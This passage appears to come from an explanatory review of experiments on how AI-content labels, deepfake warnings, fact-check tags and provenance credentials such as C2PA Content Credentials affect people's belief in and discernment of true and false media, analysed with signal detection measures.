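Psychologists identified the problem with partial labeling before AI labels existed. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2017 experiment in which 5,271 Americans saw 12 true and 12 false headlines in the style of Facebook posts. Some participants saw the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook had recently introduced, on half of the false headlines. Others saw no tags.

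The tag lowered the perceived accuracy of the headlines that carried it by 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. The perceived accuracy of untagged headlines rose by 0.011, and the rise was nearly the same for true headlines (0.530 to 0.542) and false ones (0.220 to 0.229). People became more trusting of untagged headlines (c fell) but no better at telling true ones from false ones (d′ stayed about the same), which is the reverse of blanket skepticism.

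Pennycook and colleagues argue that this reaction can be logical. Suppose a reader expects half of all headlines to be false, and knows that fact-checkers tag half of the false ones and none of the true ones. Out of 100 headlines, 50 are true and 25 are false but untagged, so an untagged headline has a 67% chance of being true, up from 50%. If the reader knows that fact-checkers tag just 5% of false headlines, the chance rises only to 51%. Readers go wrong when they overestimate coverage, and a reader who assumes that fact-checkers catch everything will believe every untagged headline.

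Some people do make that assumption. Among participants who were asked what a missing tag meant, 21.5% thought fact-checkers had verified the headline.

A second experiment asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. This time a red "FALSE" stamp marked three quarters of the false headlines. People in the control group were willing to share 29.8% of false headlines. People who saw the stamps were willing to share 16.1% of the stamped false headlines and 36.2% of the unstamped ones. They were also willing to share 44.5% of true headlines, none of which had a stamp, compared with 40.9% in the control group.

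These reactions are much larger than those in the first experiment, but the setup encouraged them. The researchers had told participants that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines. This implied that 12 of the 20 unstamped headlines had passed a check, so participants had good reason to trust unstamped headlines, far more than readers on a real platform have.

Pennycook and colleagues calculate that tags would increase both average belief in false headlines and their spread if fact-checkers tagged fewer than a third of them. The sharing figures for false headlines in the second experiment match this, with a break-even point of 32%, but those in the first give about 21%. False stories also circulate without a tag until fact-checkers reach them. In 2017, Facebook took more than three days to apply the tag after fact-checkers had disputed a story.

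### Images without a label

First Draft's *There are lots of ways to label AI content* extended the idea to synthetic media and raised the question of whether labels would create an "implied un-manipulated effect". *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) reports an April 2025 test of this with 877 German Instagram users recruited on Prolific. Each participant saw 12 posts, mostly about politics. Six showed photographs of real events, and six showed AI-made or AI-altered pictures of things that had not happened, such as the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring.

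One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI pictures, chosen at random for each person, carried a label reading either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants rated whether the event had really taken place, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

Both labels lowered the ratings of the pictures that carried them by about 0.09, or 0.27 to 0.28 standard deviations, with no detectable difference between the two wordings. Ratings of unlabeled images rose by 0.019 (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.031), about a fifth as much as the labels lowered ratings. People were already suspicious of the AI pictures without labels, rating them about 0.27 on average, against 0.63 for the photographs. With a label, the AI pictures averaged about 0.18.

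The effect of this rise on discernment depends on which unlabeled images benefited. Ratings of authentic photographs rose by 0.024, which was statistically significant, and ratings of unlabeled AI pictures rose by 0.011, which was not. The difference between the two increases was also not significant (−0.012, with a standard error of 0.013), so the results do not establish that labels help people trust real photographs without also raising trust in the fakes. The data are compatible with an equal rise for both, and even with a slightly larger one for the fakes. Pawelczyk and colleagues say that their experiment was too small to settle the question.

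The table shows three readings as changes in d′ and c among unlabeled images. The conversion assumes that ratings have a standard deviation of a third of the scale, as the published figures imply.

| Reading | Rise, photographs | Rise, unlabeled AI pictures | Change in d′ | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only photographs gain | 0.024 | 0 | +0.07 | −0.04 |
| The estimates as published | 0.024 | 0.011 | +0.04 | −0.05 |
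| Both gain equally | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0 | −0.06 |

On the first reading, labels make people slightly better at judging unlabeled images. On the last, people become more trusting, and each fake that the platform misses gains as much trust as each genuine photograph. These changes are all small, and the direct effect of the labels outweighs them. Across all 12 posts, d′ rose by roughly 0.2 on any of the three readings.

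That overall gain is largely due to the design. Every AI picture showed something that had not happened, and every photograph showed something that had, so the label was also a reliable sign of falsehood. The experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, which also paired AI images with true claims, found no such gain.

Pawelczyk and colleagues describe exposure in one place as having seen any label during the experiment and in another as having seen one before the current post, so it is unclear which definition they used. If they used the second, the posts counted as exposed came later in the session on average, and any general drift in people's ratings would be mixed in with the effect of the labels. The participants were also young, with an average age of 31, and rated their own internet skills highly.

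*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, a much larger study, reports similar results from two experiments in which 11,044 people judged political news posts whose claims could be true or false. Labels made AI images seem less authentic and made people less likely to believe the posts and less willing to share them, even when the claims were true. When only some of the AI images carried labels, people judged unlabeled content to be more authentic. Authenticity here refers to where an image came from, so this result does not by itself mean that people believed more of the claims beside unlabeled images.

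In *It Works When It Works*, Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025) found a different result with political images. Labels changed people's beliefs about an image's origin, whether or not AI had made it, but not their beliefs about whether it was true. In a follow-up, seeing labeled AI images had almost no overall effect on how people judged later, unlabeled AI images. The researchers think the missing label made the later images seem more authentic, which offset the general skepticism that the earlier labels had caused.

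In signal detection terms, the two influences push c in opposite directions, which could explain why the effect appears in some experiments and not in others. Altay and Gilardi saw no change in belief in the unlabeled headlines around their labeled ones. The explanation is tentative, because separating the influences usually takes stronger assumptions than measuring their total effect. A net effect of zero would not be reassuring if it came from some readers trusting the missed fakes too much and others starting to doubt everything.

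### Marking genuine content too

If a missing label is ambiguous, a platform can try to fix this by also marking the items it has checked and found genuine. Pennycook and colleagues tested this in their second experiment by showing a third group headlines with "FALSE" stamped on three quarters of the false ones and "TRUE" on three quarters of the true ones. The share of people who thought unstamped headlines had been verified fell from 38.3% to 16.0%.

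The table gives the share of headlines people would consider sharing, so d′ and c describe decisions to share, not beliefs. The figures for all headlines combine the stamped and unstamped ones.

| Group | True shared | False shared | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stamps | 40.9% | 29.8% | 0.30 | +0.38 |
| "FALSE" only, all headlines | 44.5% | 21.1% | 0.66 | +0.47 |
| "FALSE" only, unstamped headlines | 44.5% | 36.2% | 0.21 | +0.25 |
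| "FALSE" and "TRUE", all headlines | 43.3% | 17.0% | 0.79 | +0.56 |
| "FALSE" and "TRUE", unstamped headlines | 35.2% | 26.9% | 0.24 | +0.50 |

The second stamp removed the implied truth effect, and people separated true headlines from false ones better overall. But they were less willing to share true headlines without a stamp than they would have been with no stamps at all (35.2% against 40.9%).

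In the experiment, that affected only a quarter of the true headlines, but on a real feed it would affect nearly all of them. If a platform verified 10% of 900 true posts and people reacted as they did in the experiment, they would share about 42 fewer true posts than on a platform without stamps. The real loss would probably be smaller, because readers who see few "TRUE" stamps have less reason to doubt a post without one.

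Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing a "Human-made" or "Verified" label for images. "Human-made" concerns origin, so a genuine photograph with a false caption would qualify. In the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, labels on AI images raised belief in false claims beside photographs, and explicitly marking the photographs as human-made could raise it further. "Verified" would suggest that someone had checked the claim, which requires a fact-checker and is slow. Signed credentials could support "Human-made" labels at scale, but not "Verified" labels.

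### Missing labels in the invented example

In the second mix from the earlier example, 10% of true posts and 60% of false posts have AI images. Readers become 20 percentage points less likely to believe a labeled post and 5 points more likely to believe an unlabeled one. The table keeps those reactions the same and changes only which AI images are labeled.

| AI images that carry a label | True posts labeled | False posts labeled | True believed | False believed | d′ | c |
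|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| All | 10% | 60% | 62.5% | 30% | 0.84 | +0.10 |
| Half | 5% | 30% | 63.8% | 37.5% | 0.67 | −0.02 |
| One in seven | 1.4% | 8.6% | 64.6% | 42.9% | 0.56 | −0.10 |
| All on true posts, one in ten on false posts | 10% | 6% | 62.5% | 43.5% | 0.48 | −0.08 |

With half the labels missing, d′ falls from 0.84 to 0.67, which is well above the 0.51 without labels. The remaining labels still appear mostly on false posts, so they continue to help readers.

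Indicator found a labeling rate of roughly one in seven on Instagram. At that rate, d′ is only slightly higher than without labels, and readers believe more false posts. With these reactions, labeling increases the number of false posts readers believe whenever the platform labels fewer than a third of the AI images. In a feed of 900 true posts and 100 false ones, readers would believe about 42 more true posts and 3 more false ones. Whether that is a net benefit depends on how much harm the false posts do.

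In the last row, honest publishers label all their AI images, but only one in ten AI images on false posts carries a label. Labels are then more common on true posts than on false ones, and d′ falls below its level without labels, as it did in the earlier mix where true posts had more AI images. In the current mix, when every AI image on true posts is labeled, labels lower d′ if fewer than one in six AI images on false posts carry one.

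This imbalance could develop easily, because honest publishers leave the mark in their files and people who want to deceive can avoid it. If platforms got better at reading metadata, the additional labels would therefore mainly go to content from people who weren't trying to hide anything. The audits don't measure how far this has gone, because Indicator uploaded its own test material and AI Forensics counted AI content in general.

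Discernment could also fall if labels are spread evenly across AI images but a missing label makes only false posts more believable. Suppose readers become 5 points more likely to believe unlabeled false posts and no more likely to believe unlabeled true ones. With half the AI images labeled, d′ would be 0.55, a small gain, but with a quarter labeled it would be 0.46, a loss. The evidence on which posts benefit is mixed. In the second experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, false headlines gained more from a missing stamp than true ones did, while the estimates of Pawelczyk and colleagues tend toward the opposite pattern.

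## A warning attached to one known deepfake

Labels can fail because platforms leave them off or attach them to the wrong items. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments, with preregistered hypotheses, on the most favorable case for a label, in which the video is certainly a deepfake and viewers read a warning that identifies it as one before they watch.

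### Two filmed confessions

Clark and Lewandowsky made their own videos, so no participant could have seen them before. One appears to be secret footage of John Carter, an invented local government official, admitting in a bar to taking a bribe. An actor plays Carter in the real version, and the deepfake uses the same script with another actor's face swapped in. In a control version, noise from a slot machine drowns out the incriminating words. After exclusions, the experiments with these clips had 175 American participants in November 2022 and 275 in April 2023.

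The third experiment, in September 2024, used a different confession and had 223 participants in Britain. In the video, Amelia Palmer, an invented vegan influencer, admits that someone saw her eating meat. An AI video generator produced the fake version after training on three minutes of footage of the actor telling an unrelated story.

The 2023 experiment included a specific warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video" and a generic one, "Please be aware of the existence of deepfake videos". Participants then rated from −3 to +3 whether the person was guilty and whether the video was a deepfake, and explained their answers. The midpoint was "impossible to say", which is the sensible answer about guilt when the only evidence is a fabricated confession.

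The table gives the share of each group who judged the person guilty based at least partly on the video. In the 2024 experiment, "guilty" means that Palmer had been seen eating a burger.

| Video and warning | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | – | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Deepfake, generic warning | – | 62.5% | – |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 53.3% | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| Real, no warning | – | 89.7% | 83.3% |
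| Real, generic warning | – | 82.1% | – |
| Real, specific (false) warning | – | 65.8% | 78.9% |
| Confession drowned out | 12.0% | 10.4% | – |

In 2022, the specific warning convinced 69.3% of people that the deepfake was fake. The figure was 82% in 2023 and 60% in 2024. Unwarned viewers in 2023 could not tell the deepfake from the real video, and rated their fakeness at 0.27 and 0.33 on average, respectively. The warning raised the deepfake's rating to 1.88.

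The warning had much less effect on their verdicts. In 2023, it cut the share who judged Carter guilty from 86.5% to 47.1%, but only 10.4% of those who never heard the confession judged him guilty. The warning therefore removed about half of the deepfake's influence.

### Viewers who accepted the warning

People who doubted the warning might account for the other half. To check this, Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at the warned viewers who said the video was a deepfake. The last column of the next table is calculated from their published counts.

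| Experiment | Warned viewers who thought the deepfake was fake | Share of them who judged the person guilty | Share of the other warned viewers who did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 52 of 75 | 53.8% | 52% |
| 2023, both warnings | 47 of 74 | 44.7% | 74% |
| 2024 | 30 of 50 | 50.0% | 65% |

About half of the people who knew the confession was fake still used it to reach a guilty verdict. Recognising the fake made no difference to verdicts in 2022 and some difference later, but the groups were small, and people's own answers determined which group they were in.

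Fewer than half of those who recognised the fake gave the warning as a reason (42% in 2022, 43% in 2023 and 20% in 2024). Most pointed to something in the video, such as visual defects. Clark and Lewandowsky take this as a sign that people trust their eyes more than the label. But unwarned viewers in 2023 found the deepfake no more suspicious than the real video, so the warning probably led people to look for defects they would otherwise have missed.

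A false warning can have the same effect. When the researchers attached the specific warning to the real Carter video, viewers tended to call it a deepfake (average rating 0.97), and the share who judged him guilty fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. The same false warning hardly changed how viewers judged the real Palmer video, which they still tended to think was genuine.

### The generic warning and guilt

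The generic warning did not change what viewers said about the video's authenticity. They gave the deepfake a fakeness rating of 0.18 with the warning and 0.27 without one. Yet their ratings of guilt fell from 2.14 to 0.73, almost as low as the 0.62 after the specific warning. Ratings of the real Carter's guilt also fell, from 2.18 to 1.49.

Counting a guilty verdict after the real confession as a hit and one after the deepfake as a false alarm helps show whether this is blanket skepticism, because it separates discernment (d′) from caution (c). Each person saw one clip, so the results describe groups. Without a warning, d′ was 0.16 and c was −1.18, so viewers accepted nearly every confession and barely distinguished real from fake. With the generic warning, d′ was 0.60 and c was −0.62. The rise in c is more than twice its standard error, but the rise in d′ is smaller than its standard error.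 People clearly became more cautious, but there is too little data to establish that they also became more discerning. If 900 of 1,000 such videos were real, the warning would prevent about 24 guilty verdicts based on fakes and 69 based on real confessions.

It is odd that viewers who saw the generic warning doubted the confession more without thinking the video any more likely to be fake. Clark and Lewandowsky suggest that the cause is a general uncertainty about video as evidence. A simpler possible explanation is the order of the questions. The paper lists the question about guilt before the one about deepfakes, so unwarned viewers may not have considered that the video could be fake until after they had given their verdict. The generic warning would have raised that doubt earlier.

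If this explanation is right, the warned viewers were more consistent than the unwarned ones, who thought Carter "probably" guilty although they could not say whether the video was real. The effect is still mostly blanket skepticism, because the doubt also reduced belief in the genuine confession. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against generic warnings altogether. Their own evidence is one experiment with about 40 people per group, but it agrees with what Ternovski and colleagues found when they put a general warning above a genuine political clip.

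### Why a known fake keeps its influence

Psychologists knew long before deepfakes that false information continues to affect people's judgements after it is corrected, which they call the continued influence effect. Thorson (2016) found in *Belief Echoes* that discredited negative political information kept shaping attitudes even when the correction was immediate.

Text alone can produce the effect. In *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024) showed Americans mock social media posts accusing invented candidates of misconduct, then posts refuting the accusations. People rated these candidates lower than candidates who had faced no accusation, with effect sizes of 0.56 and 0.50 in two experiments. Two days later, the gap was smaller but still there. It also remained when the researchers counted only candidates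 whose accusation and refutation people remembered correctly, so forgetting does not explain the gap.

Studies in which people spotted the deepfake themselves found similar results. *Deepfaked online content is highly effective in manipulating people’s attitudes and intentions*, by Hughes, Fried and colleagues, reports seven studies in which 2,558 people saw or heard an invented man say either flattering or damning things about himself. Among those who recognised a deepfake, opinions of him differed by 2.18 standard deviations between the two versions, compared with 2.60 for genuine videos. People were asked about authenticity only after the clip, so some may have recognised the deepfake too late to affect their opinions.

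One explanation is that a correction leaves part of the story unexplained. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments, each with 1,250 British participants, who read about an invented hit-and-run accident. Most then saw a deepfake of a witness who named a local politician as the driver. Without her accusation, nobody knows who drove the car, and Spearing and colleagues suggest that people would rather keep a discredited answer than have none. If so, a correction should work better if it also names the real culprit. The explanation fits Carter's bribe less well, because without the confession there is no crime to explain.

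Spearing and colleagues warned viewers about the video's origin and added that its content was "likely to be false". Even so, warned viewers gave higher guilt ratings than people who had read only about the accident. With the other factors set aside, the warning accounted for 27% of the variation in fakeness ratings in one experiment and 18% in the other, but only 13% and 6% of the variation in guilt ratings. In the second experiment, a narrator introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. The warning and the bad reputation together removed only about half of the deepfake's effect.

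All these people, crimes and scandals were invented, which may have inflated the results. Participants may have treated a confession as part of a story's plot, even after being warned that it was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky concede that they cannot rule this out, although participants' written explanations showed no sign of such confusion. Studies of real politicians are a better test of the effect.

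### Reputations after a fact-check

Hameleers, van der Meer, Tulin and Dobber studied deepfakes of real politicians in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (*Communication Research*, 2026). According to Petrova's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026), they surveyed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three times within a week in 2021. Participants watched either a genuine political speech or a deepfake. In the American deepfake, Nancy Pelosi, a Democratic leader in Congress, sympathised with the rioters who had broken into the Capitol. In the Dutch one, Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, gave an extreme speech against immigration.

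Viewers rated the deepfakes far less believable than the genuine speeches, but their opinions of both politicians still fell, most of all among people who had supported them. A point-by-point fact-check, shown to some participants straight after the video, further lowered belief in the footage but did not repair the politician's reputation. Advice on spotting false news, given before the video, had almost no effect.

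Some participants saw the deepfake twice. Psychologists have often found that repetition makes a falsehood seem truer. Here it did not raise belief, but it did further damage Pelosi's reputation among Americans. Most of the damage in both countries had faded by the end of the week. In an election campaign, however, people might see a fake again before the first effect had faded, or vote within days of seeing it.

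*Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) reports a contrary result. Among 2,085 participants, fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal damaged an innocent politician's standing, but a journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the harm and in some cases eliminated it. The results may differ because a fact-check can clear someone of a specific scandal, whereas the faked speeches of Pelosi and Buma left an impression of what sort of people they were. No experiment has compared the two kinds of fake directly. For now, the evidence supports the view that fact-checks, which explain why a claim is false, can repair some and occasionally all of the damage. It does not support the same hope for a label that gives only a video's origin.

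### Labeled clips of Joe Biden

One experiment found that people remembered labels accurately, and it found no harm to the politician. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues, 2024), 204 people, mostly young adults, watched 51 short clips of Joe Biden, then the American president. About half were genuine and the rest were deepfakes. Each clip had an accurate label under it, either "actual video" or "Deepfake". After answering questionnaires, participants saw the statements again and tried to recall how each clip had been labeled.

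They correctly identified 93.8% of the deepfakes and 84.2% of the genuine clips, so they believed 6.2% of the fake statements. These averages give a d′ of about 2.5 and a c of about +0.27, a lean toward "fake". Tenhundfeld and colleagues calculated d′ for each person and reported an average of 2.84. Their own measure of bias also shows a lean toward "deepfake".

These numbers measure memory, because participants had already seen the correct answer on the screen. They may also overstate how well the labels worked, since some of the fake statements were absurd enough for people to guess the label from the words, such as a proposal to give the White House a more politically correct name. Participants who found the fake statements more believable were worse at telling real statements from fake ones. The experiment had no group without labels, so it cannot show how much the labels helped or whether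 they caused the lean toward answering "fake".

If people saw 900 genuine clips and 100 deepfakes, all correctly labeled, and remembered them this well, they would later mistake about 6 of the deepfakes for genuine clips and about 142 of the genuine clips for deepfakes. Labeling the genuine clips too did not fully prevent people from later mistaking them for deepfakes.

Participants' average liking of Biden was 3.68 on a seven-point scale before the clips and 3.77 after, a difference that could be due to chance. This is weak evidence that labels protect reputations, because everyone saw both genuine clips and deepfakes, whose effects could have offset each other, and most people had presumably made up their minds about a sitting president. John Carter, by contrast, had no reputation before his confession, so viewers knew almost nothing about him beyond the video.

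### What d′ cannot measure

Measuring a fake's influence requires comparing people who saw it with people who did not, and d′ does not include that comparison. A warning can therefore raise d′ while much of the fake's influence remains.

The 2023 experiment by Clark and Lewandowsky contains both comparisons. Without warnings, d′ for the question "is it real?" was about zero. If only the deepfake carries the specific warning, the fakeness ratings of the two videos are about one standard deviation apart, so d′ rises to roughly 1. A researcher who asked nothing else would report that the warning worked very well, because everyone who identified the deepfake would count as correct, including those who went on to find Carter guilty because of it.

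When only the deepfake carries a warning, d′ for guilty verdicts rises from 0.16 to 1.34. This looks like an even greater success, but d′ would have been about 2.5 if warned viewers had ignored the fake entirely and answered like the people who never heard the confession. Asking viewers about guilt helps, but their answers reveal this shortfall only when compared with those of the control group, which the formulas for d′ and c don't include.

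The method applies even less to attitudes, because an opinion of Pelosi is neither true nor false and so can't be scored as a hit or a false alarm. Finding out whether a label protected her requires comparing opinions of her among people who saw the labeled deepfake, people who saw it without a label, and people who never saw it.

Clark and Lewandowsky conclude that labeling is not enough and that platforms and lawmakers should consider removing or banning harmful deepfakes. Their warning left half of the deepfake's effect in place, and removal would spare later viewers that half. Removal would not help people who had already watched the video, and, like a correct warning, it requires someone to establish first that the video is fake.

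## Credentials that show where a picture or recording came from

Software companies and news organizations have also tried marking genuine material so that viewers can check where a picture or recording came from. The same technology can mark AI-made items, but marks on genuine ones raise the separate question of whether they increase belief in true items without also increasing belief in false ones.

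### How a signed record works

Content Credentials follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group that began work in 2020 and counts Microsoft among its founders. Provenance means an item's origin and history. Two works describe the system in detail: Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, and Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*. It has four steps:

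1. **Capture or generation.** The camera or AI tool that makes an item also creates a record of how it did so, known as a manifest. A publisher can instead add a record later, with its own account of the item's origin.
2. **Signing.** The device or program adds a digital signature, a code that others can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. If anyone then alters the record, the signature no longer matches.
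3. **Editing.** Each program that supports the standard adds a signed entry with the date and type of edit. If the editor combined several pictures, the entry can include the originals.
4. **Display.** A platform checks the signatures and puts a small icon on the picture. Viewers who click on it see the history.

The standard calls the record of a file's history incomplete if someone edited the file in a program that does not support Content Credentials, and invalid if someone tampered with the record. Incomplete records often have innocent causes, such as cropping a photograph in an old program.

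A valid credential shows who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether a claim about the picture is true. Young and colleagues write that trust in the content depends on how far people trust the signer. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) write in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* that a valid record can establish the chain of custody without establishing that the event took place. For example, a camera can sign a genuine photograph of a staged scene. An old flood photograph reposted as yesterday's news would also keep its valid credential, and only readers who opened the panel would see from the date that the caption was false.

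### Watermarks, fingerprints and detectors

Software adds an invisible watermark by making changes to the picture or sound itself that are too small for people to notice but that matching software can find later. Watermarks hold little information, often just a reference number. Young and colleagues recommend using watermarks together with signed records, so that if a file loses its record, the number in the watermark leads back to a stored copy.

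A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from an item and stores in a database, without adding anything to the file. A checker searches the database for items with similar codes. Young and colleagues consider fingerprints too unreliable to support public verdicts and expensive at large scale, but useful to investigators who examine items by hand. Detection software needs no preparation, because it looks for traces of AI in whatever file it receives.

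| Method | Where the evidence is | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Signed record | Attached to the file | A known signer vouched for this history |
| Invisible watermark | In the pixels or sound | A particular system marked this item |
| Fingerprint | In a database | The item resembles one already registered |
| Detector | In traces left by AI tools | The item resembles known AI output |

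People can lose or fake any of these marks, and no result in the last column settles whether a caption is true.

### Who uses them

By late 2026, the largest AI companies and several platforms used at least one of these methods. LinkedIn displays Content Credentials, Google Search gives information about AI origin, and Google's SynthID embeds watermarks in generated images, according to *Unspectacular Feed*. The design website rgb.ir reports that OpenAI offers a checker for both Content Credentials and SynthID, and that the Content Authenticity Initiative, an industry group, runs a public tool for reading credentials. C2PA keeps a public list of products that meet its standard.

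These services are more informative when they find a mark than when they find none. According to OpenAI's documentation, as described by rgb.ir, a "not detected" result does not mean that a person made the item. The tool may have missed a damaged mark, and it does not detect output from other companies' models. Platforms also often strip the marks from uploaded files, which is one reason AI labels cover only some AI content.

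### The same feed with and without credentials

Feng and colleagues ran the first test of how Content Credentials affect belief. They showed 595 adults in the United States and Britain a mock Twitter feed of nine posts with images or videos. Participants rated their agreement with a claim about each post from 1 to 5, then saw the same posts with credentials and rated the claims again. Five of the claims were true and four were false. Two of the false claims came with composites, pictures assembled from several others, and the credentials for these displayed the originals.

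In about half of the feeds, every credential was valid. In the rest, two posts had incomplete credentials and two had invalid ones. The table gives the average change in agreement. The changes in d′ and c are rough estimates based on an assumed standard deviation of 1.3 points for the ratings.

| Credential | True claims | False claims | Change in d′ | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, all others valid too | +0.02 | −0.35 | +0.28 | +0.13 |
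| Valid, some others not | +0.20 | −0.25 | +0.35 | +0.02 |
| Incomplete | −0.45 | −0.86 | +0.32 | +0.50 |
| Invalid | −1.24 | −0.57 | −0.52 | +0.70 |

Valid credentials seem to have worked as their designers hoped, because belief in false claims fell and belief in true ones held steady or rose. But nearly all of the improvement came from the two composites. Agreement with the claims beside them fell by 0.92 and 0.82 points, since anyone who opened the panel could see the separate pictures used to make each composite.

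The result was different for unedited pictures. The feed included two unedited lifestyle posts, and judging from the published figures, one made a true claim and the other a false one. The false post appears to have been a real photograph of a meteor passing near a volcano, with a claim that the meteor had fallen into it. With valid credentials, agreement with the two claims rose by 0.21 points on average, but participants' ratings moved no closer to the truth overall, so belief in the true claim and the false claim must have risen by about the same amount. For these posts, c fell and d′ did not change. Two posts are weak evidence, but the result is what one would expect when a credential confirms that a photograph is genuine and the false claim is in the caption.

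The rows for incomplete and invalid credentials are harder to interpret, because each rests on one true and one false post, and the posts differ between rows. Comparing the same post across feeds is better, because the researchers assigned the feeds at random. An incomplete credential lowered agreement with a true news item by 0.43 points more than a valid one did, and made no detectable difference to agreement with a false claim beside a composite. An invalid credential lowered agreement with another true news item by 1.16 points and with a false claim beside a video by 0.54. Both faults therefore made people worse at telling true from false, by roughly 0.3 on the d′ scale for incomplete credentials and 0.5 for invalid ones.

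Feng and colleagues attribute this to confusion between the reliability of the credential and the reliability of the content. Participants' comments support this explanation. One wanted icons in "green for trustworthy, red for untrustworthy, grey for unsure", and another proposed replacing "incomplete credentials" with "unreliable source". Yet participants rated their understanding of the new features at 4.11 out of 5. Neither the icon's design nor the name used, such as "Content Credentials" or "Content History", had a detectable effect on belief.

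The same posts with the same valid credentials also scored 0.09 points higher in feeds that included some faulty credentials than in feeds where every credential was valid.

The changes between the first and second viewings could be partly due to participants seeing the posts again, because no group rated them twice without credentials. The researchers also showed everyone where to find the icon, and a couple of participants said they would otherwise have missed it. Fewer people would open the panel on a real platform, and the improvement on composites depended on what the panel displayed.

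### A "verified source" label on speech

A positive mark can also be a plain statement that an item is trustworthy. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, tested such a statement on 47 American listeners in December 2025. Each person heard 20 recordings (5 genuine, 5 fully synthetic, and 10 genuine ones with synthetic passages spliced in) and marked any part that sounded artificial. The label "This originates from a verified source" appeared at random half of the time, whether or not the speech was real.

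Because the label carried no information, it could not raise d′. It could only have affected listeners' answers if they relied on it and accepted more of whatever carried it. Erscoi and Kinnunen found no reliable effect on detection or on ratings of the voices. Listeners marked about 3 percentage points less of the synthetic speech when they saw the label, a difference that could be due to chance. With so few listeners, though, the data are also compatible with a drop of about 7 points, and listeners marked only 19.4% of the synthetic speech overall.

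Listeners had little ability to tell genuine speech from synthetic speech (the published d′ is 0.43), so the label had little to undermine. They left 93% of the genuine speech and 81% of the synthetic speech unmarked, which corresponds to a c of about −1.2, a strong bias toward believing a recording. Some of this bias comes from the task, which counted doing nothing as accepting the recording.

The setting may also have weakened the label's effect. All the listeners played platform moderators looking for artificial speech, and half had read that a malicious group was targeting the platform's users. The experiment suggests that people who are listening for fakes do not rely heavily on an unexplained claim of verification. It provides little evidence about people who have not been told to listen for fakes, such as a family member who gets an urgent phone call.

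### "Human-made" labels

The evidence so far suggests that "human-made" marks, the opposite of AI labels, do little to restore the trust that suspicion of AI takes away.

The most direct result is available only second-hand, through Pipeline Mag's *AI Images Only Lose Trust Once Someone Suspects They're Fake* (2026), an AI-written article about a study published in *Frontiers in Computer Science* in August 2026. In that study, an AI mark lowered the perceived authenticity of images, while a human-made mark had no effect. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar result from an earlier experiment by Rae (2024), in which labels such as "human-created" affected people's satisfaction and their view of the creator's credibility, but not how trustworthy they found the content.

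One explanation is that people assume a human made an item unless they have reason to think otherwise, so the mark confirms what they already believed. In that case, human-made marks should have more effect as suspicion of AI grows. They might also help people recognize genuine photographs that look artificial, an effect that an average across many images would not show.

Perceived authenticity is a poor stand-in for trust. Fu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *From AI labels to trust*, showed 617 people a five-minute lesson on a time-management technique, made with OpenAI's Sora. Viewers who saw an AI label found the video less authentic, but the label had no direct effect on their trust in it. A "human-made" mark could likewise convince people of a video's origin without changing their trust in its content. Because everyone watched an AI-made video with the same content, the experiment did not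 test whether labels improve discernment.

That would be disappointing for true content but appropriate for false content, because a human can write a lie. The creators and viewers interviewed for *Unspectacular Feed* also said that "human-made" is an ambiguous category when so much software includes AI, and that people could use it strategically. In a later test with 15 viewers, those who approved of a creator's detailed disclosure did not always trust what the picture depicted.

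### Genuine photographs that people take for AI

The case for marking genuine content is that suspicion harms it. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) measured this harm in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, with 2,870 adults in Britain. Everyone read the same article about protests in California from *The Conversation*, a news site with academic authors. Half saw the original news agency photograph, with or without the agency's credit, and half saw a close imitation made with OpenAI's DALL·E, with or without an AI label. Participants chose whether to sign up for the site's newsletter before saying whether they thought the image was AI-generated.

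Among people who saw the genuine photograph, 47.2% thought it was AI-made when it had no credit, and 42.9% thought so when it had one. The table combines the four groups into d′ and c for judging an image's origin. Each person saw one image, so the figures describe groups rather than individuals.

| Marks | Genuine photograph accepted | AI image accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8% | 54.2% | −0.04 | −0.09 |
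| Credit on the photograph | 57.1% | 54.2% | 0.07 | −0.14 |
| Label on the AI image | 52.8% | 48.4% | 0.11 | −0.02 |
| Both | 57.1% | 48.4% | 0.22 | −0.07 |

Without marks, people could not tell the two images apart. Both marks together raised d′ to only 0.22, although anyone who read them would have known the answer. The effect of the credit alone could be due to chance. Participants spent more than 90 seconds on the page, so they had time to read the line under the picture. Most of them probably did not look at it or had forgotten it by the time they were asked.

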